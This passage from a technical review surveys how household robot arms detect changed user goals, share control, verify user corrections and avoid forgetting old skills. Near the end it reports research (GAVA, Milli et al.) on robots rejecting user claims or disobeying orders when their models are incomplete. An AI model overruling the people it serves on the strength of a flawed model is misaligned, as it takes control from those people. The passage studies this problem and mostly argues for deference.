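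The researchers measured policy error as the distance between the policy's actions and the teacher's at the same positions, and as the distance between their complete paths. On both measures, ConformalDAgger's retrained policies matched the new goal sooner than those of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger. ConformalDAgger also needed fewer interventions than LazyDAgger.

When the goal moved in three smaller stages, ConformalDAgger asked for about as much help as EnsembleDAgger at the first and last stages and more at the middle one. Its policies again adapted faster. When the goal didn't move, all four methods kept the teacher's share of control near 20%, with LazyDAgger's slightly higher, and their final policies matched the teacher about equally well.

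These results depend partly on the uncertainty threshold for asking for help. With a low threshold, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger both detected the teacher's change in strategy, but both also asked for help at 70–80% of steps before the change. With a threshold three times as high, EnsembleDAgger missed the change while ConformalDAgger still adapted. At six or seven times the low threshold, ConformalDAgger's uncertainty could also stay too low for it to ask.

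The other setting is how often the teacher steps in without being asked. When the teacher did so at 90% of steps, every method adapted quickly, so ConformalDAgger is most useful when help is scarce. Frequent help from a teacher whose strategy had not changed made ConformalDAgger's ranges too narrow, and its miss rate rose above the target.

### From straight lines to zigzags

The researchers then used a real robot arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. A person controlled it remotely for 50 demonstrations, always wiping in a straight line. The arm ran a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement. The policy used images from two cameras to plan 16 steps at a time. During deployment, the teacher either continued with straight lines or switched to zigzags. The researchers retrained each policy after 25 attempts.

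ConformalDAgger's uncertainty range never crossed the threshold when the teacher used straight lines. When the teacher used zigzags, the range crossed it halfway through the episode that Zhao and colleagues show in detail, and the robot began asking for help. The table compares the four methods after a change of teacher strategy.

| Method | Simulated cup: requests for help | Real arm: requests for help | Real arm: wiping after retraining |
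|---|---|---|---|
| ConformalDAgger | Rose sharply | Rose sharply | Distinct zigzag |
| EnsembleDAgger | Rose little | Rose slightly | Less distinct zigzag |
| SafeDAgger | Fewer than ConformalDAgger | Rose slightly | Less distinct zigzag |
| LazyDAgger | More than ConformalDAgger | Rose sharply, but not in every episode | Too little data to learn the zigzag |

All four policies still wiped in straight lines after retraining with the unchanged teacher.

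Zhao and colleagues suggest why EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger queried the teacher so rarely. The demonstrations varied as the sponge approached the board but hardly at all once it touched the board, so the policy may have been most certain in the part of the task that the teacher had changed.

The evidence from the real arm is more limited than the evidence from the simulation. The researchers judged the zigzags by their shape and reported no error figures for them. They also controlled how often the person helped, by having the interface ask for help at random 20% of the time.

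In another simulated test, an arm threads a ring onto a peg. The results show that a wide uncertainty range can come from a poor policy as well as from a change in the teacher's strategy. ConformalDAgger queried the teacher more often than the other methods and succeeded more often, both when the researchers moved the peg and when they left it in place. The policy had learned from only 30 demonstrations and was still poor, so its actions were far from the teacher's even when the teacher's strategy hadn't changed.

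### A long-run average

The guarantee covers the average miss rate over a long run. If answers arrive with probability p and the step size γ is constant, the miss rate after T steps is within (B + γ/p)/(γT) of the target α. For B = 1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, it can differ from the target by up to 15 percentage points after 200 steps and 1.5 points after 2,000. An episode in the cup simulation lasted at most 200 steps, and ConformalDAgger reset the range after each one. With these example settings and a 10% target, the guarantee would allow a miss rate anywhere from 0 to 25% in an episode.

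Chance also affects which steps get answers. With p = 0.1, a stretch of 20 steps has a 12% chance of getting no answers. Zhao and colleagues state their limit for the actual miss rate, but their proof averages over which steps get answers. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) states the guarantee for this kind of rule only for that average.

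The guarantee also does not apply to any particular moment. A robot could reach a 10% miss rate by using an unlimited range at nine steps and an empty one at the tenth, but these ranges would be useless for deciding when to ask. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) shows that, with a fixed step size, the online rule does produce an empty or all-inclusive range infinitely often.

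Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, explain why keeping the long-run miss rate on target can conflict with giving a good range at each step. The number of misses varies by chance even when the range is perfect. With a true miss rate of 10%, the number of misses in 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 9.5. An algorithm that has to keep the count closer to 100 than that must widen or narrow a perfect range to offset chance. Gui et al. prove that limiting the miss rate's deviation from its target does not worsen the long-run rate of error as long as the limit shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. A stricter limit makes the range worse at individual steps when the data are stable.

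Shrinking the steps over time avoids most of this, but it suits a teacher who doesn't change. If γ falls in proportion to 1/√t, the steps after 10,000 answers are a hundredth of their original size. A resident who changed her routine then would have to give far more answers before the arm's range adjusted. Zhao and colleagues' step size grows again after a large error, which seems better for a household, though it also makes the range fluctuate more.

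### Wrong answers and selective help

The method treats whatever the teacher does as correct. If a resident consistently shows the arm a bad way to hold a glass, the range will eventually contain her actions about 90% of the time, and the arm will learn to hold glasses badly.

Occasional random mistakes in the feedback, by contrast, can make the ranges too wide. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies online conformal prediction when some hits are reported as misses and some misses as hits. In an image-labelling test with a 10% target miss rate, the ranges grew wider as these random errors became more frequent.

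If the true miss rate is m and a share f of reports is wrong, the reported miss rate is m(1 − f) + (1 − m)f. The online rule holds the reported rate at 10%. If f is 5%, the true miss rate is 5.6%, so the range is wider than it needs to be. If f is above 10%, the reported rate stays above 10% even when the true rate is zero, so the range keeps growing and a kitchen arm using it would ask for help at every step.

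One of the researchers' remedies relies on errors having a maximum size. If q already exceeds that maximum, a reported miss must be false, so the algorithm treats it as a hit and narrows the range. This stops the range from growing without limit, but it can't identify false reports while q is below the maximum. Their other remedy adds a separate mechanism to compensate for wrong reports. They tested both on standard datasets rather than with people who teach robots.

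Real teachers are also much more likely to step in when the robot is doing something wrong. Zhao and colleagues' proof doesn't allow for this. It assumes that, once the robot's current input is known, the chance of an answer doesn't depend on whether the answer would be a miss. Suppose a resident steps in only when the arm's motion is at least 5 cm off. All her answers then show errors of 5 cm or more, and the range grows until it contains most of them, even though she is happy with nearly everything the arm does. An arm that asks for help when q exceeds 4 cm would then ask her constantly.

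The robot also needs an accurate value for p, how often a person helps, which is hard to estimate. In the experiment with coloured shapes, people corrected a robot sooner when it had a good record, so the kitchen arm's estimate of p could become wrong as the arm improves. If the arm uses p = 0.1 when the true value is 0.2, its steps are twice as large as intended. Random requests, like those in the whiteboard test, would avoid both problems, but the resident would have to answer some of them when nothing is wrong.

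### Newer methods

Most work since ConformalDAgger has improved either the statistics or the decision about when to ask the teacher for help, without testing both on users who change strategy. The 2025 method by Wang, Zecchin and Simeone adds prior knowledge of how large errors usually are and keeps the long-run guarantee. They tested it on locating devices inside buildings, with feedback on 10% to 50% of predictions. A robot manufacturer could perhaps supply similar knowledge from other homes, so that the uncertainty range starts at a sensible width.

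*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses conformal prediction to reduce the number of questions a robot asks. The robot completes an episode first and then asks only about positions far from any that the teacher has already labelled. In simulation, this method needed up to 96% fewer answers than DAgger. But if the teacher's wishes change, the robot would not ask again about positions close to those already labelled. The paper describes its method and ConformalDAgger as complementary.

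Several methods from 2026 use new signals to decide when to ask for help. *Reward-DAgger* uses a general-purpose model of task progress to decide when to hand control to a person, and its tests include a real robot arm. *MoE-DAgger* uses a policy made of several specialised networks and measures how uncertain it is about which one should act. *TimelyDAgger* studies when a VLA should hand over control, which earlier work had rarely separated from whether it should.

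These signals may well detect that a robot is struggling, but a change in its teacher's strategy is harder to detect this way. An arm that wipes a whiteboard in straight lines makes steady progress and has no reason to be uncertain, even if its teacher now prefers zigzags.

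## Handing back control, asking questions and learning a new goal

Once a robot has detected something unusual, it has to respond, often before the cause is clear. A kitchen arm has six main options.

| Response | Safe when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the input | The person can easily repeat it | The arm discards a new wish |
| Give it less weight | The cause is unclear and more input will follow | The resident has to push again and again |
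| Hand over control | The person is watching and can steer | A tired resident is left steering a hot pan |
| Ask | There is time, and the person knows the answer | Frequent questions become a nuisance |
| Stop | Nothing gets worse while the arm stands still | A tilted cup empties in one place |
| Act as if in the nearest familiar state | The person caused the unusual state on purpose and can undo it | The arm carries on through an accident |

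The arm can also combine handing back control with asking a question. If a resident pushes it off course while it holds a full cup, it can let her steer until the cup is on the table, and then ask.

### Acting as if in a familiar state

Stopping can spoil what a person is trying to do, even though it seems the most cautious response. *Imagining In-distribution States* (Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who wants to water her flowers with a robot that has only learned to carry cups. The robot moves the cup along the flower bed while she turns its wrist to pour. Its training penalised spilling, so its successful runs never included a tilted cup, and the robot may move erratically when she tilts it.

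Their method, IODA (imaginary out-of-distribution actions), works as follows:

1. Record the robot's states during successful runs like those the user has watched.
2. During use, check whether the current state is unlike all of these.
3. If it is, find the nearest recorded state and give the policy that state instead of the real one.
4. Carry out the policy's action together with the user's own command.

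Suppose the cup is 52 cm along the flower bed with the wrist turned 90 degrees, and the recorded runs contain an upright cup every 10 cm. The nearest recorded state is an upright cup at 50 cm, so the policy keeps moving the cup along the bed, as the user has always seen it do.

Eighteen people tried this once with a real robot arm, with small beads in place of water and five containers in place of flowers. Each container needed 68 g, and the error was the total shortfall. Pouring 100, 68, 60, 50 and 40 g would give an error of 0 + 0 + 8 + 18 + 28 = 54 g. Everyone also tried the unaltered policy and a version that stopped the arm from moving along the bed whenever beads were falling out.

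IODA gave the smallest error, much smaller than the unaltered policy and slightly smaller than stopping (p = 0.020). Participants also said it matched their expectations best. Stopping took longer, though many participants learned to work with it. With the unaltered policy, five participants found they could wait until the cup was almost at the far end and then pour as the arm moved back.

The advantage over stopping is tentative because so few people took part, and the task of watering evenly favours a robot that keeps moving. IODA works by hiding the unusual part of the situation from the policy. Its detector measures how unfamiliar the tilt is, not whether anyone intended it, so if the wrist had slipped and the cup held hot coffee, the arm would pour the coffee along the whole counter.

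### Yielding control according to confidence

IODA helps people reuse an old skill but doesn't learn the new task. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) presented a single system, CASA (confidence-aware shared autonomy), that detects a new task, yields control and learns the task. SARI, the joystick method described earlier, also yields control when commands look unfamiliar, whereas CASA checks whether any known goal explains the commands.

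CASA represents each goal as a cost function, as in the noisily rational model. Twice a second, it calculates how much worse the user's path is than the best path to each known goal:

excess cost = cost so far + cost of the best way to finish − cost of the best path from the start.

The confidence in that goal is

β = tk / (2 × excess cost),

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in which the user can move the arm. CASA then picks the likeliest goal and gives the user a share of control equal to min(1, 1/β). The robot's own best action for that goal gets the rest.

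Suppose a resident has steered for 10 steps in three dimensions. The best path to the usual cupboard has a cost of 100. Her path so far has a cost of 40, and the best way to finish from her current position has a cost of 90, so the excess is 40 + 90 − 100 = 30. This gives β = 30/60 = 0.5 and leaves her in full control. If the best way to finish had a cost of 63, the excess would be 3, β would be 5, and her share of control would be 0.2.

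Dividing by time matters because even a good driver's small errors add up. An excess of 3 after 10 steps and one of 30 after 100 steps both give β = 5. The result also depends on the units of cost. With 10 steps and three dimensions, the arm starts to help when the excess falls below 15. If its designers switched from centimetres to millimetres and changed nothing else, a cost based on distance would rise tenfold, and the resident with an excess of 3 would get no help. The designers therefore have to calibrate the costs before using this rule.

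### Why the likeliest goal should not take control

Many earlier systems shared control according to the probability of the most likely known goal, and this probability can be high even when none of the known goals is right.

Suppose the resident is heading for a new shelf. Her excess cost is 30 for the left-hand cupboard and 33 for the right-hand one. With β fixed at 1, her path is about 20 (e³) times as likely under the left-hand goal, so that goal gets a probability of 95%. One rule that Zurek and colleagues examined gives the robot a share of control equal to (nP − 1)/(n − 1), where P is the goal's probability and n is the number of goals. The arm would take 90% of the control and carry her cup to the left-hand cupboard. Under CASA's rule she keeps full control, because an excess cost of 30 is poor regardless of the cost for the other goal.

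When the researchers simulated an ideal path to an unknown goal, the probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1, and the rule based on probability left the user with no control. CASA's confidence in both known goals stayed low enough for the user to keep full control.

### Before and after five demonstrations

If β is below a threshold for every known goal, CASA asks the user to demonstrate the new task. A neural network learns a cost function from the demonstrations, and CASA adds this function to its list. From then on, CASA treats the new goal like any other.

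Eleven people tested this by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. The three tasks were to reach a goal the robot knew, reach a goal it didn't know, and pour from a cup, a skill it lacked. The researchers compared CASA with unassisted control and with an older method that gives the robot more control as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal.

- For the known goal, CASA did about as well as the older method. People pressed fewer keys than without help and stayed closer to the intended path.
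- For the two new tasks, before learning, CASA required less effort than the older method (p = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.005). It was nearly the same as having no assistance, as it should be when the robot yields.
- After five demonstrations of each new task, people needed fewer key presses than without help (p < 0.0001). For the simple goal, this was the only improvement. For pouring, they also did better on the other measures.

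The older method moved the arm smoothly in the pouring task because it pulled people towards a known goal and kept them from pouring. The method would have looked successful if smoothness had been the only measure.

In a survey, people rated every method low on the new tasks, except CASA after it had learned them. A robot that yields control doesn't get in the way, but people don't feel that it is helping them.

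The evidence is limited. Ten of the 11 participants were men, all were aged 20 to 30, and most had a technical background. The retest came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also used no physical robot, and Zurek and colleagues point out that steering a real arm with a joystick is harder. Clumsy steering raises the excess cost, so this could matter a great deal. If a resident with a tremor headed for the usual cupboard with an excess of 30, CASA would leave her to steer alone, although she needs help most. It might then ask for five demonstrations of a goal it already has.

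### Suggesting a goal and waiting for a yes

A robot can avoid some of these demonstrations if it can guess the new goal and already has the skills for it. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text, to guess what a person steering a mobile robot wants. The person keeps control while the model works in the background. The system queries the model several times in parallel, makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree, and takes over only after the person confirms.

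Thirteen people used it for tasks such as fetching items from a shelf and getting through a door. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 76.4% when they steered the whole time. With two older methods of inferring the target, the success rates were 40.3% and 45.0%. In one example, a person wanted to pour pasta into a pan, but the older methods identified a box of sweetener as the target because the gripper had moved closer to it.

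The answers can all agree and still be wrong, just as copies of a policy can. The confirmation makes such an error much less harmful, because a person who wanted the other shelf can say no and keep steering. All 13 participants were able-bodied. CASPER describes a goal only as a skill from its library and a target object, so it can't represent a wish to carry the cup low. It also doesn't learn new skills.

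*I See What You Want* (2026) gives the guess to a VLA instead. A model uses images of what the person has done so far to describe the task in words, and the VLA takes that description as its instruction for finishing the job. The person doesn't have to explain the task, but the VLA must still be able to do it. Song and colleagues note that earlier systems for sharing control with a VLA typically required fine-tuning for a particular task, robot or way of interacting.

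### Teaching one missing feature

Sometimes the arm knows the task but lacks one consideration, such as distance from a laptop. A full demonstration would mix this with everything else the resident cares about. An early alternative is FERL (feature expansive reward learning), which Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, designed to collect a narrower lesson:

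1. A person pushes the arm, and the arm estimates β. If β is below a threshold, it asks to learn a new feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the method, uses the same trigger.
2. The person places the gripper where the feature is strongest, such as right above the laptop, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from different heights and in different directions. Each movement is a feature trace.
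3. A neural network learns to give each position a value between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
4. The arm adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to work out the right weight.

A few traces provide many comparisons because every pair of positions on a trace can be compared. Traces in one of the experiments averaged 39 positions. Ten traces of that length would give 10 × 741 = 7,410 comparisons, plus 90 that make the traces start and end at similar values.

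FERL learned most of six features well from traces that a researcher had recorded on a real arm. It did worst on a feature meant to keep the arm from passing between two objects. It recovered the overall goal more accurately than a network trained on full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data points.

Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. The results were much closer to those from expert traces than to those from an untrained network. But the researchers had told the participants which feature to teach. A resident who pushes the arm away may not know whether she is protecting the laptop or her sleeve. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

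### Naming what the demonstrations left unclear

The arm may also have the right feature but too little information about it, as when a resident passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The method that Merker and colleagues tested, in which the arm names the unclear feature and requests more demonstrations, has five steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
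2. Compare this with simulated demonstrations by people who cared about the feature and people who ignored it.
3. Find the set of features that most probably received too little attention. A language model first removes those that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Tell the person which features are unclear and ask for more demonstrations with those in mind.
5. Learn the goal from all the demonstrations, relying mainly on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for everything else.

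Suppose the cup passes the laptop at distances of 10, 30 and 50 cm, which have a variance of 400 cm². If a variance that high is eight times as common among simulated people who ignored the laptop as among those who took it into account, and both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the resident ignored it is 8/9, or 89%.

In simulation, these requests generally let the robot recover the goal from fewer new demonstrations than requests about random features did. The small gain in the user study described earlier is harder to interpret. In another condition of that study, having the robot first show the motion it had learned made the learned goal slightly worse (−0.016), about as much as no guidance did. People in that condition often misjudged which feature was the problem.

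The improvement depended on step 5. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they used the unequal weights in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The study therefore doesn't show that the question alone leads to better demonstrations. Much of the question's value may come from giving the algorithm information about which feature the answer concerns.

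Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload either. Five people preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's motion first, and two preferred no guidance. One of those who preferred to see the motion found it easier to make a small change to an existing path. A kitchen arm could easily name the feature and show its motion. Merker and colleagues also suggest asking whether the feature matters before requesting demonstrations, which could save a resident who doesn't care about the laptop from guiding the arm three more times.

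### When the correction is false

All these methods assume that the person is right, but people also make factual mistakes. A resident may say that the salt is in the cupboard when someone has moved it. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, present GAVA (grounded advice verification and arbitration), a method that compares such a claim with what the robot has observed. It accepts the claim if the observations support it and rejects it if they contradict it. If they do neither, GAVA chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. With π as the probability that the claim is true, the losses are:

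- Accept: (1 − π) × the cost of accepting a false claim.
- Reject: π × the cost of rejecting a true claim.
- Ask: the cost of the question, plus the expected loss from an unclear or wrong answer.
- Look: the cost of looking, plus the expected loss if looking doesn't settle the matter.

In one example, a simulated user says that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. With π = 0.5 and a penalty of 1 for wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the claim, either choice has an expected loss of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so GAVA looks. The cabinet is closed, so GAVA can't tell whether the saltshaker is inside. It opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

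The researchers tested GAVA in a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each of 162 starting points, they wrote a true and a false claim in three wordings each, which gave 972 corrections. Accepting every correction was right half the time. GAVA was right every time, but this was almost guaranteed because the simulation lists everything in an open cabinet, whereas a real camera could easily miss a saltshaker behind a jar.

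A later test measured whether GAVA could save effort by using information about where objects usually are. It estimated π from the locations of objects in training games. Each action carried a penalty of 1, each question 1.75 and each wrong decision 6. Over 308 scenarios, the average total penalty was 0.52 lower with these estimates than when GAVA gave every unknown claim a probability of 0.5. With the estimates, GAVA made 4 wrong decisions, compared with 32 for a rule that used the same estimates but could neither look nor ask.

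Another rule used the same estimates and could ask the user but not look. GAVA's average cost was 0.21 lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show whether looking is better than asking. Every method completed every task, so mistakes caused delays but no failures. The study involved no people and no physical robot.

Common sense learned from other homes can also be wrong in this one. Suppose the salt is in a cupboard eight times in the training data and never in the fridge. GAVA's formula adds one to each count, so the claim "the salt is in the fridge" gets a probability of 1/10. If the loss for rejecting a true claim is 6, rejecting this one has an expected loss of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which is less than the loss of 1 for looking. The arm would reject the claim without opening the fridge, even if this family has always kept its salt there. The designers can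 make the robot less ready to overrule the people it works for by raising the loss for rejecting a true claim. At 12, the expected loss would be 1.2 and the arm would look.

### The user's right to overrule the robot

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this question with a simulated person who gives orders and sometimes chooses badly. A robot that infers her preferences from her orders can serve her better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. To do so, it needs a correct model of what she might want. If the model lacks something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model does much less harm and makes the robot more obedient.

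Suppose the arm can carry a cup low, at medium height or high, and its model only allows for "higher is better" or "lower is better". If a resident orders medium height because there is a lamp above and a laptop below, no preference in the model makes her order the best choice, so the arm would override her every time.

Milli and colleagues' remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. If there is often a mismatch, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from the model, and equally well when none were. However, the tests used simple simulated choices, and obedience has its own risks. The researchers give the example of a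 child accidentally switching a self-driving car to manual control.

GAVA's checks conflict less with the right to overrule than they seem to, because they test claims about the world, not wishes. Opening the fridge can show that the salt isn't there, but not where someone wants it kept. In a kitchen, the same words can express a claim or a wish. If a resident says "the glasses go on the left" and the arm finds none in the left-hand cupboard, she may be mistaken or may have just decided to reorganise. The arm should tell her what it found and let her decide.

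If the order is to stop, however, the robot arm should obey first and ask questions afterwards, because checking the order takes time and stopping seldom does harm.

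## Learning from new data without losing old skills

An arm that learns a resident's new goal must also retain the old ones. CASA makes this easy because it stores each goal as a separate cost function. A VLA stores all its skills in one shared set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training it on a new task can ruin its performance on earlier ones.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

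A policy with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the arm's sideways speed is a + b for a cup on the counter and b for a plate, with positive speeds to the left. It has learned a = 1 and b = 1, so it moves cups left at 2 cm/s, as the resident wants. She then teaches it to move plates right at 1 cm/s. The new data contains no cups, so training doesn't change a and lowers b to −1. The arm now handles plates correctly, but its speed for cups is 1 − 1 = 0, so it no longer moves them.

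The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would have worked for both tasks. Nothing in training pushed the weights toward these values, because a only affects cups. A large network shares millions of weights between tasks in this way, which causes catastrophic forgetting.

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) describes a real robot that gradually forgot its first sandwich-making task as it learned others. Right after learning the task, it completed all four steps. After learning one more task, it left out the steak. After three more, it dropped the bread beside the plate, and after four, it completed none of the steps.

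The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer, the average change in success rate on earlier tasks since just after the robot learned each one. A positive value means that later training improved the earlier skills on average. If the arm's success rate on task 1 is 0.9 after learning it and 0.6 after learning task 2, backward transfer is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. If learning a third task then lowers task 1 to 0.5 and task 2 from 0.8 to 0.7, backward transfer becomes (−0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.25.

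Many robotics papers report *negative* backward transfer, which is backward transfer with its sign reversed, averaged over all later stages of training. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* by Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) also includes a zero for the last task in the average, although no training followed it. This gives 0.15 instead of 0.3 in the two-task example, but with ten tasks the result is only 10% too low.

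### How much current models forget

Three studies trained VLAs on one task after another and measured how well they still performed the earlier ones. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used real robot arms and gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used success rates on sets of simulated LIBERO tasks. The table shows how many points the models lost on earlier tasks, so a negative number is an improvement. Replay means mixing some old data into the new training.

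| Study | Model and tasks | Training | Lost without protection | Lost with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | π0.5, five one-arm tasks | Imitation | 81.0 | −1.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | π0.5, five two-arm tasks | Imitation | 68.6 | −1.9 |
| Liu, Kim and colleagues | π0, LIBERO-Object | Imitation | 69.6 | −0.7 |
| Liu, Kim and colleagues | GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | Imitation | 75.8 | 8.2 |
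| Hu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | Imitation | 78.7 | Not reported |
| Hu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Without protection against forgetting, every model that learned by imitation lost most of its earlier skills. After training on five one-arm tasks, Zhu and colleagues' robot scored 0 at hanging a cup on a rack. The resistance to forgetting that Liu, Kim and colleagues report in their paper's title therefore depends on replay.

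Without replay, models forget about as much in simulation as on real robots, though Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting. They point out that the LIBERO tasks resemble one another, that the models may have seen them in pretraining, and that some studies scale the robot's actions using data from tasks it hasn't reached yet. Forgetting differs more clearly between imitation learning and reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task itself and learns from whether it succeeded.

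Hu and colleagues explain this difference by where the training examples come from. Imitation makes a demonstrated action more probable, however unlikely it was under the policy, and this can require large changes. Reinforcement learning only adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already tries, so the policy moves away from its old behaviour gradually. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics (2026)* adds a reason from a simple mathematical model: correct examples can still cause forgetting if training also copies their style. For example, if a resident always swings the cup in a wide arc when showing the arm which cupboard to use, the arm would learn the arc as well as the cupboard.

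Reinforcement learning alone didn't protect the skills. Hu and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Without LoRA, the loss rose from 0.3 to 40.9 points. With a much smaller network in place of the VLA, it was 11.4 points, but that figure leaves out most of the decline because the small network lost many skills before it was trained on them. Its average success fell from about 67% before training to 13% afterwards.

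*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can erase behaviour from earlier training. It cites work in which training collapsed when researchers removed a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to do in a kitchen because it takes many attempts, and something has to judge whether each one succeeded. Hu and colleagues' robot made about 50,000 attempts in simulation, which would take a real arm about 35 days at one minute each.

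Robot training can damage more than movement skills. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a vision-language model scored 88.87% on yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, but 0.04% after training on robot data. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-and-picture data didn't prevent the decline. In *Actions as Language* (2025), Hancock, Wu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by describing the robot's movements in ordinary words, which are closer to what the model originally learned from, and by training only with LoRA.

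### When a network stops learning well

The opposite fault is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time learns new things less well than it used to. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists dormant neurons as one symptom. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training makes a neuron's input negative for every image the arm sees, the neuron contributes nothing. Its gradient is also zero, so further training on similar images can't reactivate it.

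*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) lists several remedies: resetting units the network hardly uses, adding new weights, changing the optimiser, and rescaling the signals between layers. *Policy Plasticity Matters* reports that training on a fixed dataset before deployment can also cause the fault. Its remedy is to train a new, partly frozen network to copy the old one before the robot starts learning from its own experience.

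The causes of plasticity loss are still unclear. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, connect it to how much randomness the policy adds to its actions, and tested their policies on a real seven-joint arm. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most experiments switch tasks abruptly, and finds that gradual change reduces the problem. A household robot may therefore have less trouble when residents' habits drift than when a new resident moves in.

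Zhu and colleagues found no sign of lost plasticity in their longest sequence, which had ten tasks and used replay. On new tasks, the robot scored an average of 8.7 points higher than models each trained on a single task. But a robot arm that stays in a kitchen for years may have to learn hundreds of things, far more than this sequence tested.

Methods against forgetting fall into four families. All of them have to leave the robot some freedom to learn.

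| Family | What it stores | Main cost | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Some of the old data | Keeping recordings of the household and training on them again | Situations missing from the stored data |
| Penalties on change | The old weights and how much each one matters | Slower learning of new tasks | Weights that could safely change together |
| Separate parameters | A small module for each task | A growing collection of modules | Choosing the module, and sharing skills between tasks |
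| Fixed weights with a memory or rules | Past cases, verdicts or written lessons | Searching and updating the memory | Outdated lessons, and movements the robot never learned |

### Replaying old data

Replay would solve the problem in the example with cups and plates. If the training data still contained a cup, lowering b would produce an error for the cup, and training would raise a to compensate.

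A robot may need very little old data to retain its earlier skills. Zhu and colleagues' robot replayed 25 of the original 500 demonstrations of each earlier task while learning its fifth one-arm task. Backward transfer, the effect of new learning on performance in earlier tasks, was +1.5. It was +0.25 with two demonstrations per task and −8.95 with one. With 25 demonstrations per task, the robot's average score was 97.2, compared with 82.6 for a model trained on all five tasks at once for the same number of steps.

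How often the robot replays stored data also matters. Backward transfer was −21.1 when 5% of training batches came from stored data and +8.7 when 50% did. But at 50% the robot learned new tasks less well, so Zhu and colleagues chose 20%. This setting failed when one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, because one-arm training suppressed the movements of the idle arm. They had to raise the share to 30% and replay two-arm tasks twice as often as the others.

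Liu, Kim and colleagues found that pretraining makes replay more effective. With 100 stored frames per task, about 2% of the data, the VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 points, while smaller networks without pretraining lost 40 to 50. They write in their introduction that there is often zero forgetting with a store this small, but their figures support this only for the larger store of 1,000 frames. They also found that a few steps of further training could restore skills that seemed lost.

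Replay can fail in ways that an ordinary retest doesn't reveal. Ruiz and colleagues trained π0 with 1,000 stored frames per task. In the usual scenes, it lost at most 2.6 points on any of four sets of tasks. When they retested the old tasks with changes such as a different camera angle, object layout, lighting or wording, it lost 40, 48, 42 and 16 points on the four sets, and its success often fell to nearly zero after one or two more tasks. The network's internal activity still contained the objects' positions, but in a different form than in familiar scenes. A developer who retests the kitchen arm only in its original kitchen layout could wrongly conclude that it has forgotten nothing.

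In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found another hidden failure, which they call instruction takeover. In two training runs, a VLA learned to put a bowl on the stove, succeeding in 43 and 39 of 50 trials. It then learned to put the bowl on a cabinet while replaying 100 frames of the stove task. Afterwards, when told to put the bowl on the stove, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 trials. Doubling the number of old examples in each training step didn't stop this.

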